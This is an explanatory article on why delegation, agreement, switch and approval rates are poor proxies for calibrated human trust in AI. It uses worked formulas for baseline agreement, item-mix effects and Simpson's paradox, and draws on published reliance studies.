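# Why delegation rates and agreement rates are poor proxies for calibrated trust in AI

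## What do delegation and agreement rates measure, and what is calibrated trust?

Calibrated trust in an AI system is trust that corresponds to what the system can do, both overall and from case to case. A user who trusts too much lets errors through, and one who trusts too little rejects good work, so researchers and companies want to know how well calibrated users' trust is. Because people's behavior is much easier to observe than their trust, many studies and product reports use counts of behavior as a measure of trust, such as how often users hand over a task, approve a proposed action, or end up with the same answer as the AI.

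Suppose an AI drafts 100 replies to customers, of which 80 are fit to send and 20 contain a mistake. Two reviewers each approve 70. One reads closely and approves 68 good drafts and 2 faulty ones. The other approves at random, which on average lets through 56 good drafts and 14 faulty ones. Both reviewers have a 70 percent approval rate, even though the random one lets through seven times as many faulty replies on average.

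### The rates and the set-ups that yield them

Four rates recur in this field, and they differ mainly in what stands in the denominator.

| Rate | What one counts | Out of | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | items on which the person's final answer equals the AI's | all items | wherever person and AI both answer |
| Switch rate | items on which the person changed to the AI's answer | items on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's | only where the person answers before seeing the advice |
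| Delegation rate | items the person hands to the AI to decide or carry out | all items | where the person can hand work over |
| Approval rate | the AI's actions or outputs that the person lets through | everything the AI proposed | where the person reviews before release |

The override rate is the complement of the approval rate.

In a sequential design, the person answers alone, sees the AI's advice, then answers again. This yields both an agreement rate and a switch rate, which can differ widely. Someone whose first answer matches the AI's on 60 of 100 items, and who then switches to the AI's answer on 10 of the other 40, has an agreement rate of 70 percent and a switch rate of 25 percent. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, require the first answer because without it nobody can tell whether a person followed correct advice or already held the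 same opinion. They exclude items on which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

In a concurrent design, the AI's recommendation is on the screen from the start, and the person follows it or overrides it. The person gives no first answer, so there is no switch rate to measure. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, still prefer this design because in many real decisions people make no independent judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, and because stating a first guess may anchor them to it. Both points seem fair. The sequential design gives more information, but about a slightly artificial way of working. Most laboratory studies accept that trade-off, but most deployed products can't require users to answer first.

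When a person delegates an item entirely, they may give no answer of their own, first or final, so only the delegation rate can be measured. Even then, researchers must decide what counts as delegation, because people often hand over part of a task and keep the rest.

None of these counts includes whether the AI was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how experiments measure reliance, criticizes agreement and switch rates for this omission, and the criticism applies equally to delegation and approval rates.

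### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Recent papers on AI advice still take their definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 *Human Factors* review, *Trust in automation*. The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. Lee and See link the two with a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour.

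A person's intention to rely on a machine also depends on workload, the effort of engaging the machine, perceived risk and confidence in their own skill. A lack of time or a wrongly configured system can then stop them from acting on that intention. So people may trust a machine without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank client, who may distrust an adviser but still conclude that the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

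Responsibility is one of the stronger influences on delegation. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some knew they were handing it to an automatic controller, while others believed they were handing it to a human operator, though the same controller was used in both cases. Trust was more closely tied to the decision to delegate when participants knew the controller was a machine. Lee and See suggest that participants may have felt ultimately responsible for what a machine did, but saw responsibility as shared with a human colleague. If so, the delegation rate depended partly on who participants felt was responsible for the result.

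In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at one technology company spend 30 minutes using an AI coding agent to build a prototype for predicting which employees would leave a firm. Beforehand, participants rated how much they trusted AI with data-science work and how comfortable they were delegating it. The participant with the highest score, a product manager with strong data skills, directed the method manually and reviewed the output critically. The participant with the lowest score, a designer without those skills, delegated the implementation, saying, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to."

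Participants who were more hands-on tended to get less of the work finished (a rank correlation of −0.59), so time pressure gave everyone a reason to delegate, whatever they thought of the agent. Another designer said they would not hand over a vaguely defined task in one go if they had to present the result to leadership and be responsible for it.

Ma and colleagues studied only twenty people and call their findings hypothesis-generating. Trust and expertise were also correlated in this group, so their effects are hard to separate. But two such cases are enough to show that someone with little trust can delegate often and someone with a lot of trust can delegate rarely.

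Default settings also affect these rates. Ma and colleagues note that the interfaces of current AI agents make it increasingly easy to waive approvals altogether. A user who does this once changes every later count, even if their opinion of the agent stays the same.

People do tend to rely on what they trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' questionnaire scores for willingness to rely on the AI and how often they followed its advice. The scores still leave about 82 percent of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

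Reliance also affects trust. Lee and See point out that people learn what a machine can do largely by using it. An operator who starts out slightly wary may never switch it on, and so never gets a reason to trust it more, while a slightly more trusting colleague uses it, sees it work and relies on it more. Small initial differences in trust can therefore lead one operator to work entirely by hand and another to rely entirely on automation. A rate measured at the end of this process reflects both that history and the operators' judgement of the machine.

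### What makes trust calibrated

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and capability by three properties.

Calibration, in the narrow sense, is how closely a person's trust matches the machine's capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and leads to misuse. For example, when the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Trust that falls short of capability is distrust, and leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

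Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose one translation system is right on 60 percent of sentences and another on 90 percent, and a user expects 74 percent from the first and 76 percent from the second. The systems' accuracy differs by 30 percentage points, but the user's expectations differ by only 2. The user's average expectation, 75 percent, matches the systems' average accuracy but is little help in deciding which system to use.

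Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions or times. When functional specificity is high, a person's trust varies across a system's functions and modes. For example, a user who knows that an AI summarises contracts well but adds up columns badly will trust it only with the contracts. When temporal specificity is high, trust changes with the system's performance, such as after a fault, an update, or a shift to conditions that the system handles poorly. Trust with low temporal specificity reflects only the long-run record, so it lags behind the system's current performance.

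All of these properties relate what the person expects to what the machine can do. A delegation or agreement rate measures the person's behaviour, which depends on many things besides their expectation, and it doesn't measure the machine's capability at all.

Much of the later literature studies behaviour rather than the attitude of trust, under the name of appropriate reliance, which means relying on the AI only where that is the better choice. According to Schemmer and colleagues, earlier research had mostly tried to maximise how much advice people accepted. That goal makes sense if the advice is assumed to be perfect or the adviser is trying to sell something, but it makes less sense for an imperfect system meant to help its user.

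The appropriate reliance rate depends on the kind of errors the AI makes, so no single rate indicates good judgement. If the errors are random and can't be spotted, a person who is less accurate than the AI should always follow it. Schemmer and colleagues cite the case of automation that is right 99 percent of the time and a human who is right half the time, where the appropriate reliance rate is 100 percent. If the errors are systematic, such as misreading handwritten dates, a person may learn to recognise them and can then do better than either party alone by judging case by case. The appropriate rate then depends on how often such cases arise.

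### Reliance level and discrimination

The two reviewers at the start of this section relied on the AI equally often but in different cases. The reliance level is how often a person relies on the AI, and discrimination is how well they choose when to rely on it. Most problems with raw rates come from conflating the two.

Some notation makes the difference exact. Let *q* be the share of items on which relying on the AI is right. Let *H* be the correct-reliance rate, the share of those items on which the person relies on it, and let *F* be the wrong-reliance rate, the share of the remaining items on which the person relies on it anyway. Then

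reliance level = *qH* + (1 − *q*)*F*.

With 80 good drafts in 100, *q* is 0.8. The careful reviewer approved 68 of 80 good drafts and 2 of 20 faulty ones, so *H* is 0.85 and *F* is 0.10. Both are 0.70 for the random reviewer.

- Careful: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70
- Random: 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.70

The gap between *H* and *F* measures discrimination, and it is wide for the careful reviewer and zero for the random one. A log of approvals gives only the left-hand side of the equation. Even if *q* were known, the single equation would still have two unknowns, *H* and *F*, and *q* is usually unknown too.

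*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also separates how often people follow an AI from which recommendations they follow. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, which is a switch rate in the terms used here. The framework addresses an apparent conflict in published experiments. Teams of a human and an AI often did better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people relied on the AI too little. Yet most of the loss came from people accepting wrong recommendations, which is usually defined as relying too much. Both can be true, because people can follow the AI too rarely overall and still follow it on the wrong items. Two people with the same reliance level accept the same share of the recommendations that differ from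 their own, so any difference in their results must come from which ones they accept.

Experiments show that people can follow AI advice more often without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed the advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When an AI is right more often than wrong, a general increase in following its advice will raise such a score even if people get no better at spotting its errors.

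*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, reports on an evaluation of three interventions meant to curb overreliance on language models. All three reduced overreliance in at least some configurations, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. According to the review, adding friction can shift reliance broadly without helping people separate good advice from bad.

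A 1993 study reported by Lee and See suggests that more trust in automation does not simply mean less checking. When the automation's reliability was constant, people with a stronger general tendency to trust automation, as measured by a questionnaire, detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while less trusting people detected 18.7 percent. This is one study, and Lee and See offer only a tentative explanation, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

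### Why the rates are popular

Delegation and agreement rates are easy to collect because a company's software already records which suggestions users accepted, which tasks they handed over and which actions they allowed. Nobody has to check whether the output was any good. Acceptance is also the right thing to count if the company wants to measure uptake.

Estimating *H* and *F* takes much more work, because someone has to establish whether relying on the AI was right for each item. A switch rate doesn't require this, but it does require first answers, which means paying people to do the work unaided before they do it with help. In the design that Guo and colleagues use as an illustration, 200 participants each judge 20 criminal defendants alone and then judge the same 20 with AI advice. The unaided round adds 4,000 judgements to a modest experiment.

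Open-ended work is even harder to grade. Ma and colleagues had two graders with data-science expertise check 160 separate scores for their 20 participants' notebooks. In 11 of the 15 notebooks that contained a trained model, the model predicted a quantity that the agent had constructed from the model's input variables, which made the model's accuracy meaningless. None of those 11 participants noticed the flaw, and measuring how much work they had delegated would not have revealed it.

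## How much agreement arises when a person ignores the AI?

A person who never sees an AI's answers will still match many of them. If both are usually right, they will usually give the same answer, because a question normally has only one right answer. Baseline agreement is the agreement rate when the person doesn't see the AI's answers. It doesn't depend on trust, and it often accounts for most of the agreement rate that a study or product reports.

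### Two possible answers

Suppose every item has two possible answers, such as "fraud" and "no fraud". The person is right with probability *p* on every item and the AI with probability *a*. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that knowing whether the AI is right on an item tells us nothing about whether the person is. The two agree when both are right, which happens with probability *pa*. They also agree when both are wrong, because with only two options there is only one wrong answer to give. So

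baseline agreement = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*).

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses this expression to calculate how often a person and an image-recognition network would both be right or both be wrong about a picture by chance.

Suppose a person is right 75 percent of the time and an AI is right 60 percent of the time. Both are right on 45 percent of items and both are wrong on 10 percent, so they agree on 55 percent. If a new AI that is right 90 percent of the time replaces the first, both are right on 67.5 percent and both are wrong on 2.5 percent, so they agree on 70 percent. Agreement has risen by 15 percentage points, even though the person hasn't seen an answer from either AI. A company that used agreement to measure trust would wrongly conclude that the upgrade had increased users' trust.

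Rearranging the formula gives (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*a*, so each extra point of AI accuracy adds 2*p* − 1 points of agreement. That is half a point for a person who is right 75 percent of the time, and zero for someone who guesses, who will agree with any AI half the time.

The formula is symmetric, so the person's accuracy affects agreement in the same way as the AI's. With the AI still at 90 percent accuracy, novices who are right 60 percent of the time agree with it on 58 percent of items, and experts who are right 90 percent of the time agree with it on 82 percent. The experts' higher agreement rate is not evidence that they trust the AI more, because in this example neither group knows what the AI answered.

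Researchers who study group judgement use the same relationship for a different purpose. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that, without a record of past performance, the similarity of people's decisions can serve as a proxy for their accuracy, because more accurate people agree more often on correct choices. This works only if people do better than chance.

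### How well the formula fits real data

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check the formula. It reanalyses ten datasets containing over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. Because it tests a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks any tie, it reports how often people disagreed with the AI without having seen its answer. On average they disagreed in about a third of cases, and so agreed in about two thirds. Agreement ranged from 51 percent for telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones to 80 percent for experienced endoscopists classifying lesions in the colon.

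In one dataset, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative. They were right 88 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. The formula gives 75.8 percent agreement, and the observed figure was 78 percent. For the hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. The formula gives 50.7 percent agreement, and the observed figure was 51 percent.

A third dataset contained news headlines that people rated as true or false. The AI was right on 52 percent of them, counting its "unsure" answers as wrong. Because this is close to chance, the formula gives an agreement rate between 48 and 52 percent however accurate the people were. They agreed with the AI on 52 percent of the headlines.

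I think the hotel reviews are the most instructive case, because the AI did far better than the people, yet they agreed with it barely more than half the time.

 The people were close to guessing, and that alone kept agreement low. They could not have distrusted answers they had never seen.

### More than two answers

With *K* possible answers, two wrong answers no longer have to match. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, handle this for language models taking multiple-choice tests by assuming that wrong answers spread evenly over the *K* − 1 wrong options. Two wrong answers then match with probability 1/(*K* − 1), and

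baseline agreement = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)/(*K* − 1).

Each extra point of AI accuracy now adds (*Kp* − 1)/(*K* − 1) points of agreement. That amount is positive when *p* is above 1/*K*, so agreement rises with AI accuracy for anyone who does better than blind guessing.

When a person chooses among four options and is right 75 percent of the time, raising the AI's accuracy from 60 to 90 percent increases baseline agreement from 48.3 to 68.3 percent. This 20-point increase compares with 15 points when there are two options. Extra options lower the baseline but make it more sensitive to the AI's accuracy.

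Real mistakes rarely spread evenly, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If every mistake falls on the same tempting option, the two-option formula applies again. If the person and the AI never make the same mistake, baseline agreement is just *pa*, the chance that both are right. Baseline agreement could therefore be from 45 to 55 percent for the AI that is right 60 percent of the time. For the AI that is right 90 percent of the time, the range is only 67.5 to 70 percent, because it makes few mistakes that the person could share.

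Raw agreement rates are also hard to compare between tests with different numbers of options. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which measures whether language models endorse their own answers when asked to evaluate them, corrects its agreement rates for this reason. Studies of people have the same problem. In the worked example with the weaker AI, cutting the options from four to two raises baseline agreement from 48.3 to 55 percent without changing anyone's accuracy.

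### Adding some reliance

Now let the person see the AI's answer after giving their own. Assume that they never abandon an answer the AI shares, and that when the two differ they change to the AI's answer at a fixed switch rate. Then

final agreement = baseline + (1 − baseline) × switch rate.

Set the switch rate at 30 percent and return to the two-option example. With the weaker AI, final agreement is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.30, or 68.5 percent. With the stronger one it is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30, or 79 percent. The person gives way equally often in both cases, but agreement differs by 10.5 points. The stronger AI actually changes fewer answers, 9 percent of all items compared with 13.5 percent, because there are fewer disagreements to begin with. (In practice the switch rate may itself move when the AI improves.)

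A switch rate of 30 percent is realistic. Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues estimate that the AI disagreed with people and was right in 21 percent of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13 percent. When they disagreed, people adopted the AI's advice 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent of the time if it was wrong. These averages imply a switch rate of about 29 percent and final agreement of about 76 percent, including the 66 percent of cases in which people agreed with the AI before seeing its advice.

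A high baseline can also hide real changes in reliance. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants were right 65 percent of the time on their own and the AI was right 75 percent, so the formula gives a baseline of 57.5 percent. At that baseline, a 10-point rise in the switch rate adds only about 4 points to final agreement.

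In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared people who saw the AI's prediction alone, with a confidence score, or with an explanation. Switch rates differed between the groups (p = 0.028), but agreement rates did not measurably differ (p = 0.537). This is weak evidence because the experiment included only 27 people, but the result is what one would expect if baseline agreement diluted the effect.

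Zhang and colleagues measured trust with both agreement and switch rates but considered the switch rate stricter. *Why not both?* (2023) also treats switching as the stronger indicator of reliance. Agreement rates are still common, however. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, describes agreement and switching as "two widely used indicators" of reliance, though it also reports measures restricted to cases of initial disagreement.

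Researchers can estimate the baseline even when participants give no first answer. When a study had different people work with and without AI, Berger and colleagues used the people without AI as a control group. For each case, they calculated what share of the control group disagreed with the AI, then how far the answers of the people who received advice had moved towards the AI's answer. This separates adopting the AI's answer from happening to share it, but it requires recruiting a second group.

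### When one answer is much more common

Agreement can be high even when neither side has any skill. Suppose two judges never look at the cases and each say "no" at random 90 percent of the time. Both say "no" on 81 percent of items and both say "yes" on 1 percent, so they agree on 82 percent. If each said "no" half the time, they would agree on 50 percent. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, a paper on human coders, concludes that raw agreement figures can't be interpreted because the agreement expected by chance depends on how many categories there are and how often the coders use each.

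In fraud checks, medical screening and content moderation, most cases are negative, so a reviewer and an AI may each clear nearly everything. They will then agree on most cases, even if neither can recognise a problem.

The formula based on accuracy does not account for this effect. Suppose one case in ten really is a "yes". Each of the random judges is then right 82 percent of the time, and the formula predicts agreement of only about 70 percent. This is too low because the formula treats each judge as equally likely to be right on every item. Both judges are right on 90 percent of the "no" cases but only 10 percent of the "yes" cases, so they tend to be right and wrong on the same cases.

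### When the same items are hard for both

Difficulty has a similar effect. A blurred scan is hard for a radiologist and for an AI, and a clear one is easy for both. To allow for this, give each item *i* its own accuracies, *pᵢ* for the person and *aᵢ* for the AI, and assume that errors are independent once the item is fixed. With two options, agreement on that item is

*pᵢaᵢ* + (1 − *pᵢ*)(1 − *aᵢ*) = 1 − *pᵢ* − *aᵢ* + 2*pᵢaᵢ*.

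Averaging over all items gives the earlier formula, with average accuracies in place of *p* and *a*, plus one extra term:

baseline agreement = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) + 2 Cov(*pᵢ*, *aᵢ*).

The covariance is the average of the products *pᵢaᵢ* minus the product of the two averages. It is positive when the person and the AI do well on the same items. Athreya and Malladi (2026) derive the same term in *More Accurate, Less Human*, where they compare vision models with human observers. With *K* options and evenly spread mistakes, the multiplier is *K*/(*K* − 1) instead of 2.

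Suppose half the items are easy, with the person and the AI both 95 percent accurate, and half are hard, with both 55 percent accurate. Each is right 75 percent of the time overall, and from those averages alone we would expect them to agree on 62.5 percent of items. But they agree on 90.5 percent of the easy items and 50.5 percent of the hard ones, or 70.5 percent overall. The 8-point difference is twice the covariance between the person's accuracy and the AI's across items, which is 0.04.

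If easy items make up 80 percent of the set instead of half, agreement rises to 82.5 percent, even though the person and the AI are as accurate as before on each kind of item. A company could produce this rise by extending a tool from difficult cases to routine ones.

The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the person is 95 percent accurate on half the items and 55 percent on the rest, while the AI is 55 percent accurate on the first half and 95 percent on the rest. Both still average 75 percent, but they agree on only 54.5 percent of items. Of the three pairings, this one has the lowest baseline agreement, and it is also the one where each has the most to gain from the other.

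The extent to which people and AI find the same items difficult varies by task and system. Geirhos and colleagues found that on line drawings, the image-recognition networks of the time shared hardly more difficulty with people than independence would predict, while people shared far more with one another. Athreya and Malladi tested newer systems on object silhouettes and found much more overlap with people. Whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a silhouette correlated at 0.81 with the share of ten human observers who recognised it.

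Zhang and colleagues also found shared difficulty in their income task, where people did worse on cases where the AI had low confidence. They had drawn equal numbers of cases from five bands of AI confidence, which lowered the AI's accuracy from 84 percent on ordinary test data to 75 percent. A random sample would have included more cases that were easy for both people and the AI, so baseline agreement would probably have been higher.

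The table gives the size of each effect in the worked examples, which all involve two options and a person who never sees the AI's answers. The sizes depend on the values chosen, and when several causes change together, their combined effect is not simply the sum of the separate effects.

| Cause | Held fixed | What changes | Baseline agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | Person right on 75% | AI accuracy, from 60% to 90% | 55% to 70% | +15 points |
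| Human accuracy | AI right on 90% | Person's accuracy, from 60% to 90% | 58% to 82% | +24 points |
| Label base rates | Both answer at random | Share of "no" answers, from 50% to 90% | 50% to 82% | +32 points |
| Shared difficulty | Both right on 75% overall | From equally hard items to half easy (95%) and half hard (55%) | 62.5% to 70.5% | +8 points |

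## Why can delegation and switch rates move without any change in judgement?

Delegation and switch rates avoid the problem of baseline agreement because they count how often people hand an item to the AI or drop their own answer for the AI's, which they can do only when an AI is there. But each rate is an average over a set of items, so it can rise or fall when the mix of items changes, even if the person treats each kind of item exactly as before.

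### How the delegation rate depends on the items

Suppose a clerk can type in invoices or pass them to an AI that reads printed invoices correctly and handwritten ones wrongly, so the clerk should pass on only the printed ones. The clerk has a rough idea of what the AI is good at, and passes on 80 percent of the printed invoices and 50 percent of the handwritten ones. The correct-reliance rate *H* is 0.8 and the wrong-reliance rate *F* is 0.5.

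If half the invoices are printed, the clerk passes on 40 printed and 25 handwritten invoices out of every 100, which makes a delegation rate of 65 percent. This is the earlier formula for the reliance level, with *q* as the share of printed invoices:

delegation rate = *qH* + (1 − *q*)*F* = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

Now suppose a large supplier switches to printed invoices, and *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The clerk passes on 72 printed and 5 handwritten invoices out of every 100, so the delegation rate rises to 77 percent even though the clerk still treats each kind of invoice as before.

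Other changes could have produced the same rise while the mix of invoices stayed the same.

| What happened | *q* | *H* | *F* | Delegation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 65% |
| More invoices are printed | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 77% |
| The clerk gets better at choosing | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 77% |
| The clerk passes on more handwritten invoices | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 77% |
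| The clerk passes on invoices at random | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 77% |

A log of delegations looks the same in the last four rows, and only estimates of *H* and *F* would tell them apart.

Rearranging the formula gives *F* + *q*(*H* − *F*), so each extra point of *q* adds *H* − *F* points to the rate. The rate therefore moves most for the people who choose best. A clerk who delegates every printed invoice and no handwritten ones has a delegation rate equal to *q*, which rises from 50 to 90 percent in this example. A clerk who delegates 77 percent of each kind stays at 77 percent whatever the mix.

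The formula always holds, but *H* and *F* don't always stay fixed when *q* changes. Suppose the invoices stay the same, but an upgrade lets the AI read handwriting too. The clerk decides before seeing any of the AI's work, so if nobody mentions the upgrade, the delegation rate stays at 65 percent. Before the upgrade, the clerk wrongly passed 25 invoices in every 100 to the AI and wrongly kept 10. Afterwards, the clerk wrongly passes on none and wrongly keeps 35. The clerk has gone from mostly relying on the AI too much to relying on it too little.

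People who see the AI's output before deciding, by contrast, see more good output after an upgrade. Their *H* and *F* are more likely to hold steady, although *F* may rise if the AI's remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

### Why looking only at disagreements doesn't help

Counting only disagreements removes baseline agreement, but the AI's accuracy still affects which disagreements remain.

With two possible answers, exactly one side is right whenever the two differ. If their errors are independent, the AI is right and the person wrong with probability *a*(1 − *p*), and the person is right and the AI wrong with probability *p*(1 − *a*). Among disagreements, the share on which switching is right is therefore

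*q* = *a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *a*)].

Suppose a person is right 75 percent of the time and, when they disagree with the AI, switches to its answer 40 percent of the time if it is right and 20 percent of the time if it is wrong. With an AI that is right 60 percent of the time, every 100 items include 15 disagreements where the AI is right and 30 where the person is right. The AI is therefore right in one third of disagreements (*q*), and the switch rate is 27 percent. With an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, those counts become 22.5 and 7.5, so *q* is 0.75 and the switch rate is 35 percent. The switch rate rises even though the person is no more willing than before to accept either a good answer or a bad one.

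The size of the shift depends on how well people tell good advice from bad. With the averages from Berger and colleagues' ten datasets (34 and 20 percent), the same upgrade would raise the switch rate by only about 6 percentage points.

Switch and agreement rates also depend on the person's own accuracy. If the AI is still 90 percent accurate and *H* and *F* are still 0.4 and 0.2, novices who are right 60 percent of the time switch on 37 percent of disagreements, and experts who are right 90 percent of the time switch on 30 percent. The experts switch less often because the AI is wrong in a larger share of their disagreements. But they end up agreeing with the AI on 87 percent of all items, compared with 74 percent for the novices. A researcher would conclude from switch rates that the experts trust the AI less than the novices do, and from agreement rates that they trust it more, even though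 both groups respond to right and wrong advice in the same way.

### How the item mix can reverse a trend

Behaviour and item mix can also change at the same time, with opposite effects on the delegation rate. For example, a team might start by using an AI mainly for hard items, then extend it to routine work, while everyone delegates more of each kind.

| | Share of items, before | Delegated, before | Share of items, after | Delegated, after |
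|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard items | 80% | 70% | 30% | 80% |
| Easy items | 20% | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| All items | 100% | 60% | 100% | 45% |

The delegation rate rises by 10 points on both hard and easy items but falls by 15 points overall, because the mix shifts towards easy items, which the team delegates less often. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. If the mix had stayed at 80 percent hard items, the overall rate would have risen to 70 percent. The shift makes it 25 points lower. Analysts can correct for this by re-weighting both periods to the same mix if they have each item's difficulty, but many product logs contain only the overall rate.

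The mix of users can have the same effect. If 100 keen early users delegate 60 percent of their work, and 300 cautious users who delegate 20 percent then join them, the average falls from 60 to 30 percent without anyone changing their habits. (This assumes everyone has the same amount of work.)

Users can differ greatly in how much they use an AI assistant. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, gave 50 students access to one while they carried out 16 tasks on a website, such as creating a post or deleting a user. Stable differences between students accounted for about half the variation in how many messages they sent to the assistant. Even among the half who were told to use it as much as possible, some rarely did.

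Real delegation rates also vary widely with the type of item. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which nine teams of experienced players drafted AI teammates. On some questions, an AI could buzz in and answer unless its team had muted it, so leaving it unmuted was a way to delegate. Muting rates ranged from 30 to 100 percent depending on the theme of the round. Teams muted up to 30 percent more on topics that the AIs found harder, such as music and spatial reasoning. The AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of muting.

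The choice of themes therefore strongly influenced the average muting rate. It probably doesn't explain the whole range, because teams drafted new AI teammates for each round, and the 16 available AIs ranged in accuracy from 30 to 80 percent.

### Difficulty, self-confidence and beliefs about the AI

People often compare how well they expect the AI to do with how well they expect to do themselves. A hard item lowers their expectations of themselves, which makes delegation more attractive even if their expectations of the AI haven't changed. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) cites earlier work in which users were more inclined to delegate difficult tasks, especially when trust and motivation were high.

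Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured both expectations in 240 American adults. Each participant worked through ten items in each of three tasks: checking grammar, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures. On each item, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 30 percent of the grammar items, 60 percent of the travel items and 90 percent of the picture questions.

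With the other rating held constant, participants who rated the AI 10 points higher had about 21 percent higher odds of delegating, and those who rated themselves 10 points higher had about 14 percent lower odds. If a harder batch of work lowered someone's self-confidence by 30 points but left their opinion of the AI unchanged, these estimates imply that their delegation rate would rise from 50 percent to about 61 percent.

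That figure is only a rough guide because Biswas and colleagues didn't manipulate confidence, and they asked people how confident they were about the task in general, not about each item. On the first item of each task, before any feedback, confidence had no measurable effect on delegation.

Delegation also varied by task. Among participants who gave the AI the same rating, the odds of delegating were about three times as high for picture questions as for grammar, and more than twice as high for trip planning as for grammar. Biswas and colleagues didn't equate the difficulty of the tasks, so the cause is uncertain. But an assistant that handled more picture questions and fewer grammar checks would probably show a higher delegation rate even if users rated its accuracy no higher.

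Biswas and colleagues found that participants revised their beliefs about the AI in the right direction on average, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. For example, if someone puts the AI's accuracy at 60 percent and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen nine answers, one more correct answer should raise their estimate to 64 percent. The researchers inferred how firmly participants held their beliefs by asking what they would think after a correct answer and after an incorrect one. Because beliefs change slowly, a delegation rate may keep rising after an upgrade, long after the AI has stopped improving, as users' beliefs catch up.

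Beliefs about the AI may also have carried over between tasks. Participants who rated it 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 points higher at the start of the next, even though the tasks had little in common. But some people may give higher ratings throughout, which would produce the same pattern. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the carryover shrank to 0.4 points and was indistinguishable from zero. That comparison had only two observations per person, so it can't show whether beliefs carried over.

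Delegating hard items can look like poor discrimination if the AI finds the same items hard. Suppose half the items are easy, and the AI gets 95 percent of the easy items and 55 percent of the hard ones right. A person who delegates 20 percent of the easy items and 70 percent of the hard ones relies on the AI for 38 percent of the items it gets right and 65 percent of those it gets wrong. This policy may still be sensible if the person would do even worse than the AI on the hard items.

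Not everyone delegates more when the work gets harder. One data scientist in the study by Ma and colleagues trusted AI more than most participants did, and reads only summaries of an agent's output in daily work. But when a dataset is unfamiliar, this person does more of the early work by hand to understand the task.

### Reasons to delegate that have nothing to do with trust

Suppose someone believes that an AI gets a certain kind of task right 90 percent of the time, and that fixing a mistake would take an hour. If they delegate without checking, they can expect to spend an average of six minutes per task fixing mistakes. Someone who can do the task reliably and only wants to save time should therefore delegate it if it would take them ten minutes, and do it themselves if it would take five. If a mistake would take three hours to fix, the average rises to 18 minutes, and they should do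 the ten-minute task themselves too.

The decision changes again if checking is quick. If a two-minute check catches every mistake, and the person then redoes the task by hand, delegating even the five-minute task takes two and a half minutes of their time on average. The person believes throughout that the AI is right 90 percent of the time, but their decision changes with how long the work takes, how serious a mistake would be and how easily they can check.

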